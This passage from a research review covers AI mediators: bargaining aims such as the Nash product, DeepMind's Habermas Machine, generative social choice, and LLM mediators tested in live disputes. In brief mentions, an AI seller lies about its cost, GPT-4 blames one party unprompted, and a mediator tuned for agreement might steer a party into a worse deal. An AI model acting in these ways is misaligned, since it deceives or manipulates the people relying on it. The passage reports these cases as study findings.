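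A simple program that always proposed a full swap would have matched the mediator's success with exact values, reaching the maximum in all 30 markets, provided that the parties accepted any trade that benefited them. The test is therefore better evidence that self-interested agents will accept an efficient proposal than that a language model can find one in a difficult negotiation. A test with ten resources would have demanded more skill from the mediator.

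The comparison also doesn't show that moving the information from the parties to the mediator caused the improvement, because, as Erdogan and colleagues point out, the objective, the prompt and the way of communicating all changed at the same time. The negotiators each tried to maximize their own gain, while the mediator tried to maximize the total. The negotiators could also reply to an offer with a greedier one, while the parties to mediation received a single proposal and could not counter it. That difference alone could account for much of the improvement. If B had been able to make a counteroffer, it might have turned down 80 in the hope of getting closer to 200.

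All four models tested did better in direct talk when they had only rankings, so the test is weak evidence about models such as Claude Sonnet 5, which needed exact values to find good trades. These weaker negotiators may gain the most from a mediator.

Finally, the mediator started with the parties' true values, whereas a real one has to get them from parties who may not know their own priorities very well. The mediators in Hale and Gratch's disputes could also see each side's stated preferences, but when participants restated them afterward, the new rankings matched the old ones only moderately (an average correlation of 0.58). AI parties may also lie, as one seller in Erdogan and colleagues' price negotiations did about its cost.

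### Total gains or a balanced deal

A mediator that knows everyone's values still has to decide what to aim for. In the example market, this choice matters a great deal to both parties. The table shows four trades in which A gives up all 4 of its X.

| B gives | A's gain | B's gain | Total gains | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Y | 320 | 80 | 400 | 25,600 |
| 3 Y | 230 | 120 | 350 | 27,600 |
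| 2 Y | 140 | 160 | 300 | 22,400 |
| 1 Y | 50 | 200 | 250 | 10,000 |

A mediator that maximizes total gains proposes 4 X for 4 Y, which gives A four times B's gain. One that maximizes the Nash product proposes 4 X for 3 Y. Letting B keep one Y raises B's gain by 50% and lowers A's by 28%, so the product rises even though the total falls by 50. Letting B keep a second Y would raise B's gain by another 33% but lower A's by 39%, so the product would fall. A mediator that maximizes the smaller gain would still propose 4 X for 2 Y, because the smaller gain rises from 120 to 140.

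The product comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). Nash looked for the deal that two rational bargainers would agree on if each fully knew the other's preferences. He required that no other deal be better for both, that parties in identical positions gain equally, and that ruling out deals they would not have chosen anyway make no difference. He also required that the result not depend on the units in which each party measures its gains. Only the deal with the highest product meets all these conditions. The agents in the trading game had the full knowledge Nash assumed, but they often used it to push for lopsided deals. A mediator can apply his rule without either party learning the other's values.

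Nash's example is a barter much like the trading game. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. Weiss and Helmedag observe that it seems odd for Bill to hand over the ball, which is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. If he kept it, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18, but the individual gains would be 14 and 4, and their product would drop to 56.

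The units in which parties report their values can change which trade a mediator proposes. Suppose B reports its values on a scale three times as large, as 180 for X and 120 for Y. A mediator that adds up the reported gains now finds 560 for the full swap and 650 for 4 X in return for 1 Y, so it proposes the trade that B would have demanded. The Nash product triples for every trade, so 4 X for 3 Y still has the highest product. The experiment avoided this problem by making each agent's two values add up to 100. In a real dispute, one party might rate its priorities out of 10 and the other out of 100, so a mediator that maximizes the total first needs a common unit. The Nash product doesn't need one, although a party can still influence the outcome by misstating how strongly it prefers one resource to the other.

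Payments between the agents would remove most of the conflict between the two aims. If the values in the worked market were in dollars, the agents could make the full swap and A could pay B $120. Each would then gain $200. B would do as well as with its most aggressive demand, and A would gain four times as much as under that demand. Nash likewise concluded that parties who can pay each other should choose the deal with the highest total gain and split it equally. The espresso deal at $925 with delivery by Friday does this. A mediator therefore has good reason to look for a side payment before it gives up any of the total gain to balance the shares.

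When side payments are impossible and the mediator is dividing goods that nobody owns yet, such as an inheritance, there is a strong case for maximizing the product of the parties' gains. Suppose two heirs share 100 identical coins, each worth 1 to the first heir and 3 to the second. Maximizing the total gives all 100 to the second heir, while maximizing the product gives each heir 50. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) proves a more general result about rules that choose a division by maximizing some function of the parties' gains. Only rules equivalent to maximizing the product guarantee that removing a fixed number of goods from one party's share would end another party's envy of it. This is true however large the fixed number is.

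The result doesn't carry over directly to trades, because the parties already own something. If the 5 X and 5 Y in the worked market belonged to nobody, the product would be highest with all the Y going to A and all the X to B, the same allocation as a full swap. But B's original holdings are worth 220 to B, while A's are worth 130 to A. Measured from those starting points, B gains little from a full swap, so the Nash product is highest when B keeps one Y. Whether that is fair depends on whether B deserves its better starting point, which a mediator can't settle by calculation.

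The parties may also disagree about the rule. A does best if the mediator maximizes the total, and B does best if it helps whoever gains less. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied what happens when developers train agents separately to follow different rules. In one of their games, the agents receive 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, 2 and 2 if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. The first option has the higher total, and the second is better for the worse-off agent. Agents cooperated slightly less well with new partners than with their training partners when both had learned the same rule, and much less well when they had learned different rules.

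The agents coordinated better when they could switch between several rules, and failed only when they had no rule in common. But a flexible agent ended up following the rule of a partner that refused to switch, so a partner could exploit its flexibility. A mediator can prevent this by applying one rule to both sides. The parties will probably accept a rule more easily before they know which of them it helps.

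Without such a rule, the division can depend on which company's model a party uses. When copies of the same model negotiated Liang and Xu's supply contracts, buyers took an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

If a developer doesn't state the mediator's objective, the mediator may maximize total gains by default. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B to divide goods among several people, using problems from an earlier study of human subjects. Unless told to be fair, the models tended to maximize the total gain. Even when asked for the fairest division, they rarely chose the one with the most equal gains, which people often preferred. Only GPT-4o made much use of money to reduce inequality.

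These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently favored equal gains when choosing from a list of possible divisions. A mediator might therefore propose fairer deals if it first drafted several, worked out what each party would gain from each, and then chose among them.

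## Drafting statements that a divided group will accept

In experiments with thousands of people, Google DeepMind tested a mediator that drafts several proposals and chooses among them. Groups discussed political questions, and the mediator had to write a short statement that members with opposing views could all endorse. The experiments measure how well a language model can write for several people at once, which any mediator that drafts proposals has to do.

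### An early consensus system

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. People in the UK, in groups of four or five, each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The model used these opinions to generate 16 candidate statements. A second model, the reward model, estimated how strongly each person would agree with each candidate, based on what that person had written. The system combined these estimates into a group score for each candidate and showed people the one that scored highest.

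Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, the writing model on the statements that participants had rated highest for quality. They trained the reward model on participants' ratings of how much they agreed with statements.

The group score came from a family of formulas:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

u₁ to uₙ are the n members' predicted levels of agreement, and α determines how heavily W penalizes inequality among them. When α is 0, W is the average of these levels. As α approaches 1, W approaches the nth root of their product, which ranks candidates in the same order as the Nash product. As α grows without limit, W approaches the predicted agreement of the least satisfied member.

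In Erdogan and colleagues' trading game, these three aims lead to three different trades. In Bakker and colleagues' experiments, the choice of aim made no reliable difference to either average agreement or that of the least satisfied member. One likely reason is that a sentence that pleases one member need not take anything away from another, whereas a unit of Y can go to only one side.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a Chinchilla model that was only prompted more than 70% of the time. They preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time, although members had not written those opinions to win agreement. Members started out on different sides in about half of the discussions, and in 41% of those, the system produced at least one statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

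A system could win agreement by writing pleasant generalities that suit any group. To test for this, Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out of the model's instructions. Excluded members agreed with the statements less than included members did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, though both rated the quality of the writing about equally. The statements therefore depended on what the members had written.

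### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the successor to this system, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will reach agreement if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions.

The group spends about 15 minutes on each question, and its members never talk to each other. Each member first has five minutes to write an opinion in private. A fine-tuned Chinchilla model then uses all the opinions to write 16 candidate statements. A smaller reward model predicts how each member would rank the statements, and a simulated election picks the winner using these rankings as votes.

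The machine repeats this process to produce several winning statements. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule selects one to return to the group. Each member then writes a private critique of this initial winner. The machine drafts revised statements from the original opinions, the initial winner and the critiques, and the members rank these too. Finally, they choose between the initial and the revised winner.

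Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara are discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the model has drafted three statements:

- P: lower the age for all elections.
- Q: lower it for local elections first, then review the results.
- R: keep the age at 18 and teach more politics in schools.

Ana wants the change, Ben opposes it and Cara is undecided. The reward model uses their written opinions to predict how much each person would like each statement.

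| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Cara | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 15 | 11 |

Each statement is one person's favorite, so counting only first choices would produce a three-way tie. The machine instead compares the statements in pairs. Ben and Cara prefer Q to P, and Ana and Cara prefer Q to R, so Q wins both comparisons by two votes to one.

The earlier system would also have chosen Q, which has the highest total and therefore the highest average. But suppose Ana writes so forcefully that the reward model raises her score for P from 7 to 13. P's total would rise to 16, overtaking Q's. The election result would not change, because P was already Ana's first choice. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), gives this as a weakness of adding up scores, because people can gain influence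 by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

Rankings have their own difficulty because majorities can run in a circle. If Ben ranked Q last, P would beat Q, Q would beat R, and R would beat P. The machine uses the Schulze method, which resolves a circle of three by ignoring the narrowest majority. Here all three majorities would be equally narrow, so the result would be a tie. Ben would then have a chance of getting R by misstating his second choice.

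The Schulze method also handles near-duplicates well, which are common when one model writes all the candidate statements. Suppose four of seven people want to lower the voting age and three want to keep it. The model writes one statement for keeping it and two almost identical statements for lowering it. If the four split evenly between those two, the statement for keeping the voting age wins a vote on first choices, three to two to two. Under the Schulze method, adding a near-copy of a statement doesn't split its support.

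### How people responded

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. In every round, the other members saw one statement from the human and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly and rated its quality higher.

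This lead was modest, and the human mediators were amateurs, unlike the professionals in Bergen and Kraus's study. Neither they nor the machine received critiques in this experiment. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and participants tended to rate longer statements higher. But the machine still led in endorsement after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. It also took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

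Another 155 people from outside the groups judged the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. A mediator benefits from looking impartial, because parties have less reason to confide in a mediator they suspect of taking sides. The outside judges saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

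The discussions also changed some people's minds. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within a group as the percentage of members on one side of the question minus the percentage on the other. A group of five split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60. Across three sets of groups with 1,692 members in total, average agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so a rise of 8 points is equivalent to one such change in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

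In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statements. Their agreement didn't change, so seeing other views probably isn't what brought the earlier groups together. However, these participants also wrote no critiques, so either the statements or the critiques could explain the difference. An exploratory analysis suggests it was the statements, because groups with human mediators also wrote no critiques but converged to a similar degree in the rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's. A statement that people like may bring them closer together whoever writes it.

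#### Majority and minority views

A mediator could win high average ratings by repeating what most of the group thinks. To test for this, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to convert each text into numbers and measured where it fell on a line from "no" to "yes" on the question. They then estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to the position of the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to object, and the revision takes those objections into account.

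The members themselves moved slightly more toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The measure of minority influence records only how far a statement leans toward yes or no, so a statement can lean by exactly the right amount and still omit the reason that the minority cares about most.

#### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most of the earlier participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a more representative test, Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. These participants discussed nine questions in small groups over three weekly sessions in 2023. Endorsement was about as high as before, and agreement within groups rose again. On five of the questions, opinion across the groups also shifted in one direction.

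| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two shifts and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved in the direction the machine's statements leaned, which would have suggested that the model was steering them. But every group in the assembly used the machine, so the results can't separate the machine's influence from the effect of spending time thinking about the questions. The assembly also heard no expert testimony, which is standard in a real one.

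### Which steps made the difference

The evidence is clearest that the critiques help. In the three main sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques and then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. Participants ranked that version's statements higher, so the content of the critiques improved the drafts.

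The evidence on ranking is harder to interpret. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. In the earlier system, fine-tuning the writing model seems to have mattered more. Using a statistical model, Bakker and colleagues estimate the effect on agreement at 0.40 for fine-tuning and 0.12 for adding the ranking step. Both findings can be true, because the later system used a different reward model and combined its predictions differently. Tessler and colleagues attribute the effect to the predictions and the vote together, so it is unclear whether the Schulze method works better in practice than a simple average.

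Predicting people's preferences may be harder for a language model than writing. Tessler and colleagues found that their system, built on Chinchilla, did better than a version built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model that they prompted but did not fine-tune. They attribute this mainly to their system's reward model, which was trained on people's rankings. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and current models may need less special training.

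These experiments, like the studies of private questioning, don't isolate the effect of privacy, because every participant wrote opinions and critiques in private.

The experiments also involved small groups. For larger ones, Tessler and colleagues propose working in layers. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would draft a statement for each table, then combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and finally combine the ten clusters. Participants could check the result at every level. But Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking the endorsement of very large groups may produce short, bland statements, and a view held by one person at each table could disappear in the first round. (Having AI agents deliberate on people's behalf would be cheaper still, but only useful if the agents' views were as varied as the people's.)

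### Several statements instead of one

On some questions, no honest statement will satisfy everyone. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a language model to write a set of statements, each representing an equal share of the group. The statements may contradict each other.

Suppose five statements are to represent 100 people. The process scores each statement by its 20th-highest rating, so a statement scores well only if at least 20 people like it. It looks for the statement with the highest score, assigns it to the 20 people who like it most, and sets them aside. It then repeats the search among the remaining 80 people, then 60, until everyone has a statement.

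Fish and colleagues prove that this process guarantees what they call balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, if a group of at least n/k people would all rate the same statement at θ or higher, then at least one of them is assigned a statement that he or she rates at θ or higher. The statement they agree on can be any that someone could write, including one that the model never produced.

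The proof uses the first round in which the process sets aside a member of any such group. The whole group is still present when that round begins, so there is a statement that at least n/k people rate θ or higher. The process picks the best statement by this standard, so everyone it sets aside in that round, including the group's member, must rate their statement at least θ. This guarantee stops the process from ignoring an entire group, but it doesn't ensure that every member gets a good statement.

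The proof also assumes that the language model never makes a mistake in predicting ratings or finding the best statement. Fish and colleagues tested how close GPT-4o came, using survey answers about abortion from 100 US residents. Its predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it predicted the correct order 86.7% of the time. It wrote good statements for groups of like-minded people but was bad at identifying those groups, so Fish and colleagues used a separate clustering program to find them.

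Fish and colleagues then used the process to write five statements and asked another 100 US residents to rate them. For comparison, the same people rated five statements that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt containing everyone's answers. For each set, the researchers divided the raters into five blocs of 20, one per statement, choosing the division that gave the highest average rating.

| Raters' view of their assigned statement | Full process | Single prompt |
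|---|---|---|
| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Captures their view "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Captures their view less than "well" | 1 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

The full process did only slightly better than a single prompt. Fish and colleagues also looked for groups that the statements had ignored. The guarantee would fail only if 20 people all preferred another statement in the required way. The largest such group they found had five people for the full process and nine for the single prompt, although the only alternatives they could check were the statements in the other set. The main advantage of the process may be that people can inspect its rule and know what it is supposed to deliver.

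In a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how much of the guarantee still holds when the model makes mistakes. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit, so that larger groups get more text. If nine people in ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, nine-tenths of the words go to the first view. With 100 people and a limit of 100 words, a group of 20 is normally entitled to a 20-word statement.

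Suppose the model finds statements with only 80% of the support of the best one, and overlooks any that use more than 80% of the allowed length. A group then has to be 1 / (0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 1.56 times as large to be sure of representation, or 32 people instead of 20. If the model's predicted ratings can also be wrong by one level in either direction, the guaranteed rating falls by two levels. These are worst cases, and the process did much better in simulations with random errors.

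Boehmer and colleagues tried the new process on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Its average ratings of 3.4 to 3.9 out of 6 were higher than those of four simpler methods on every dataset. But GPT-4o both wrote the statements and rated them, by predicting what the people who wrote the reviews and suggestions would think. To keep the test independent, they used a different method of prediction for scoring than for writing. The two methods agreed only loosely, so at least one of them must be a poor guide to what people think.

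### Is agreement the right goal?

Some political theorists object to the Habermas Machine's purpose. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can help people deliberate but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it includes everyone's moral views. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that the machine's designers have misread Habermas. On Volpe's reading, Habermas thought people need some consensus before they can have the right kind of discussion, and he didn't want them to organize their discussions around reaching it.

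In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that the design simplifies deliberation, narrows what counts as political and gives people a secondary role. The objection has some force, because participants write, rate and rank but never question each other or have to answer an argument. Someone may change sides for a good reason, or only because a well-written paragraph seemed to speak for the group.

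Tessler and colleagues offer a general reply in their 2026 paper. The paper does not mention either critic, and they first presented it in April 2025, before either article appeared. They use "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they personally believe it. A group statement can therefore record that members agree on one point and disagree on another, which sets the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. People may also accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, even if they dislike its content. Tessler and colleagues say the machine's statements are proposals for people to criticize, revise or reject, and should not become binding policy.

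A statement can describe a disagreement accurately, which is a good answer to the charge that the machine forces people to agree. But the machine selects the statement that members are likely to rank highest, so it will describe a disagreement only if they like that description, and they may prefer a statement that glosses over it. A developer could correct for this by scoring candidate statements on whether they identify the main points of conflict as well as on their popularity.

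Tessler and colleagues concede that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy, but they say that privacy lets people say what they think without worrying about how others will react. In surveys after the discussions, participants usually felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwelcome pressure to adopt a view.

Other researchers would keep the technology but limit its authority. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that such statements should help a group find its direction, like a compass, and that treating them as binding decisions is dangerous. Zaghouani proposes letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them. To check whose views influenced a clause, the system would remove one person's contribution, rewrite the statement and see whether the clause changed. Zaghouani has published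 this design but not yet tested it.

The objection is weaker in most negotiations, because the parties are there to reach an agreement. Still, a mediator trained to maximize the number of agreements may learn to talk a party into a deal that is worse than walking away.

### From a statement to a deal

Nobody in these experiments had to give anything up. A participant who endorsed a statement in favor of higher taxes didn't pay more tax. But a party negotiating a deal may refuse terms it considers fair because it can't afford them.

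Vague wording is also more useful in a statement than in a deal. The café and the restaurant would probably both endorse the statement "The espresso machine should change hands soon, at a price that is fair to both sides." They would still have to settle whether that means $850 or $950, which is what they were arguing about. A mediator that has learned to write what people will endorse may be good at finding words that each side can interpret in its own way. When payment is due, the two sides can then end up arguing about what the statement meant as well as the price.

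The Habermas Machine's election would also need changes, because with only two voters it can pick a deal that both prefer but ties when they disagree. The café and the restaurant would each gain $45 more from $925 with delivery by Friday than from $850 with ordinary delivery, so both would vote for the first deal. But if the choice is between $900 and $925, both with delivery by Friday, the café would vote for the lower price and the restaurant for the higher one. Rankings alone can't break this tie. The Nash product can, because it is higher at $925.

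With three or more parties, a majority can choose a deal that leaves someone worse off than no deal. In a negotiation, that party walks away and the deal may collapse, while an outvoted member of a political discussion is only disappointed. A mediator would therefore have to discard every draft that any party would refuse before choosing among the rest. Its predictions would also have to be more accurate. The café may reject a proposal if the reward model overestimates the café's limit by $50, whereas slightly overestimating how much Ben likes a statement only means that he rates it lower than expected.

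Sometimes parties negotiate over the text itself. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI mediators could help them draft a political platform, a law or an international agreement, but they call this use more speculative and would leave the details of high-stakes agreements to existing methods of negotiation.

They also acknowledge that the Habermas Machine depends on people stating their opinions sincerely, and that participants may behave differently when the outcome affects them. In the study, critiques improved the statements and gave the minority more weight, and participants had little reason to complain about a draft they liked. But if the café learns that objections tend to lower the price, it has a reason to object to $925 even though it would gladly pay that much.

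## Stepping into disputes between people

The Habermas Machine responds after everyone has written, so its timing is fixed. A mediator in a live dispute has to decide after every message whether to speak. If it does, it can calm the parties, clear up a misunderstanding or suggest a trade, and it can press its suggestion gently or forcefully.

Disputes are also angrier than the haggling over the espresso machine. The parties already have a relationship, and at least one of them feels wronged. Hale, Kim and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026) that anger can win concessions when people negotiate a new deal but tends to provoke retaliation in a dispute. Each side then grows more hostile, and neither looks for terms that both could accept.

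### Early systems and the trouble with ratings

*LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) described an early mediator built on a language model. The platform hosted text chats about small legal disputes and used GPT-4 in three ways. When a party typed an inflammatory message, the platform offered a calmer version, which the party could send, edit or ignore. It could also draft messages for a human mediator, or write to the parties without human review.

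Westermann and colleagues listed four possible triggers for messages that the system sent by itself: a long silence, a heated exchange, a fixed number of messages, or a request from one of the parties. They built only the request trigger. With it, the model doesn't have to judge when to speak, but people in a furious argument may not think to ask for help.

The evaluation consisted of a few examples, and one shows how easily a mediator can take sides. Two people were arguing over a camera that had broken in the mail. The human mediator asked GPT-4 to find out the camera's model, value and condition. GPT-4 drafted the question, but it also told the seller that the packaging was partly to blame.

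*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) was a more systematic test, using 50 disputes written for the study. Each had four messages, on subjects such as noisy dogs and missing parcels. For each dispute, GPT-4o and a member of the research team separately chose up to three types of intervention, such as shifting the focus from the past to the future, from 13 in a Canadian government guide. Both then wrote a message based on the types the human had chosen. Evaluators compared the results without knowing which came from the model.

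Evaluators judged GPT-4o's choice of intervention to be at least as good as the human's in 62% of disputes, and its message at least as good in 84%. Excluding ties, they preferred GPT-4o's choice of intervention in 22 disputes and the human's in 19. GPT-4o's advantage in wording was much larger: they preferred its message in 60% of disputes and the human's in 16%. None of the writers or evaluators was a trained mediator or a native English speaker, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge may have favored the model.

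A larger problem is that nobody answered the messages. In one dispute, A wanted B to delete a photo of A from social media, and B made fun of A. The human's message told B to delete the photo because keeping it was illegal. GPT-4o's message suggested that B post a different picture that both would enjoy. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message but judged only how it read, so the test can't show which message would have persuaded B to take the photo down. A well-written message can also come too late, or interrupt two people who were about to settle by themselves.

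Researchers still use ratings because they are easy to collect. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) also relied on ratings and simulated users to study whether language models could calm online flame wars.

### Judging when to speak

Hale, Kim and colleagues tested whether a model can detect when a dispute needs a mediator. They used KODIS, a collection of role-played disputes between an online buyer and seller, in which no mediator took part. GPT-4 read 1,782 of these disputes one exchange at a time and scored the need for intervention from 1 to 10. Its scores averaged 5.51 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.16 in those that ended in agreement. The scores were also higher when participants later reported more frustration, which GPT-4 could infer only from the text.

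The model can therefore recognize a dispute that is going badly. But the averages cover whole conversations, including the final messages, when a breakdown is easy to see. They also don't show that a message from GPT-4 would have prevented a breakdown.

*AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (2025) first reported the team's second test, in which 106 people each compared an intervention by GPT-4 with one by a novice human mediator. Of these, 71 preferred GPT-4's intervention and 35 preferred the human's. Raters also thought GPT-4's timing was better. The test used only disputes in which both mediators had chosen to speak, so it couldn't show whether either should have stayed silent.

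Hale and colleagues then ran 98 live disputes in which a third person mediated. The parties reached agreement in 81% of disputes when the mediator spoke at least once and in 77% when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be chance. Afterward, GPT-4o read each dispute without the mediator's messages and marked where it would have stepped in. The researchers measured the distance, in messages, between the mediator's timing and the model's. If the mediator spoke after the third message and GPT-4o would have spoken after the sixth, the distance was 3.

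In the half of the disputes where the timing matched best, 11% ended in impasse, compared with 29% in the other half. This looks like evidence that GPT-4o has good timing, but the measure has a flaw. When neither the human nor the model would speak, the distance is 0, a perfect match, and both are most likely to stay silent in a calm dispute that would have ended well anyway. In addition, if one of them makes an extra intervention, the distance grows by 1 with every later message, so long disputes tend to score badly. A close match may simply be the mark of an easy dispute. (The statistical link between timing and impasse was also only marginal.)

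The reasons for intervening are more informative, because impasses were significantly less common when the human mediator's reasons, such as escalation or a misunderstanding, matched those GPT-4o gave at the same points. This comparison excludes disputes in which the mediator never spoke. The result is only a correlation, because nobody assigned mediators to behave more or less like the model.

AI mediators have some reason to speak early in a dispute. According to RSI's *How Well Can an AI Facilitator Recognize Emotions During Dispute Resolution*, which summarizes related work by Hale, Gratch and others, anger is self-reinforcing in a dispute, and so is compassion if someone expresses it early. But in *SoCRATES* (2026), a test in which models played all the parties, early and frequent messages didn't make up for a lack of useful content.

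### An AI mediator in live disputes

In their September 2026 experiment, Hale and Gratch put an AI mediator into live disputes with people. Each of 164 participants played a seller whose buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed the wrong one had arrived. The seller had refused a refund and thought the buyer had misread the listing. The buyer and seller had also posted bad reviews of each other. They had to settle the refund, the buyer's review, the seller's review and any apologies.

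GPT-4o always played the buyer, which was meant to produce more disputes that needed a mediator. In the earlier disputes, impasses typically happened when a seller responded angrily to an angry buyer, but many human buyers never got angry.

Sellers divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each mattered to them. They could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a deal that served those priorities, but got no bonus if either side walked away. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away.

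Fifty-nine disputes had no mediator, 50 had a human novice recruited online, and the remaining 55 had an AI mediator. The novices earned a larger bonus if the parties made good use of the possible trades. Both kinds of mediator saw the two sides' priorities and read nearly the same instructions. They were to let the parties settle the dispute themselves if possible, and to step in for reasons such as personal attacks, deadlock, misunderstandings, unreasonable demands or a request for help.

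The AI mediator consisted of two models. After each message, GPT-5 mini scored the need to intervene from 1 to 10. If the score was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message. Running the slower model only after a high score kept the conversation moving. Hale and Gratch had chosen the threshold by trying several on recorded disputes. The AI spoke an average of 7.1 times per dispute, compared with 6.2 times for the human mediators.

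#### How much there was to trade

Because sellers set their own priorities, some disputes offered more room for trades than others. Hale and Gratch measured this integrative potential (IP) by comparing the buyer's points, b, with the seller's, s:

IP = 1 − (b · s) / (‖b‖ ‖s‖)

The dot means the same as in the trading game, and ‖b‖ is the length of the list b, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. IP is 0 when both sides divide their points in the same proportions and 1 when they care about entirely different issues.

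The buyer's points were always the same: 57 for the refund, 14 for its own review, 16 for the seller's review and 13 for an apology. The sellers' averages, in the same order, were 38.9, 30.3, 15.7 and 15.1. For a seller with exactly these priorities, b · s is 3,089 and the lengths are 62.2 and 53.9, so

IP = 1 − 3,089 / (62.2 × 53.9) ≈ 0.08

A second seller worries mainly about reputation and gives 70 points to the buyer's review and 10 to each of the other issues, which raises IP to about 0.59. If the two sides agree on a full refund in return for removing the buyer's review, while the seller's review stays up and nobody apologizes, the buyer scores 57. The second seller scores 80 under this deal, but the first would score only 46, because the first loses many more points on the refund.

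#### Results

The table shows the main results. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the conditions made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Result | Statistical support |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's negative emotion, before and after a mediator's message | Fell from 0.24 to 0.18 with the AI; no significant change in the other conditions | Significant difference between conditions (p = 0.01) |
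| Seller's positive emotion | Rose from 0.09 to 0.14 with the AI | Significant rise, but no significant difference between conditions (p = 0.11) |
| Impasse | 47.3% with the AI, 54.2% with no mediator, 58.0% with a human | Not significant (p = 0.53) |
| Seller's points | AI better than human mediators when IP was high | Significant (p = 0.04) |
| Buyer's points | Same direction | Not significant (p = 0.16) |
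| Joint points (buyer's plus seller's) | Same direction | Marginal (p = 0.056) |

The best-supported effect is the drop in negative emotion after the mediator speaks. Anger often passes without help, so this drop might have happened anyway. To check, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark where it would have stepped in during the disputes with no mediator, and they found no significant drop in negative emotion at those points.

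The measure is rough. GPT-4.1 rated the emotion in each message, and its ratings agreed moderately with people's ratings for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03), which also count toward the negative score. The seller's next message may also have been partly a reply to the mediator, and people may be more polite to a mediator than to an opponent.

The experiment was too small to show whether the AI mediator reduced impasses. The impasse rate was 7 percentage points lower with the AI than with no mediator, but this result is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 25 points lower to 11 points higher. Reliably detecting a real difference of 7 points would take roughly 800 disputes per condition.

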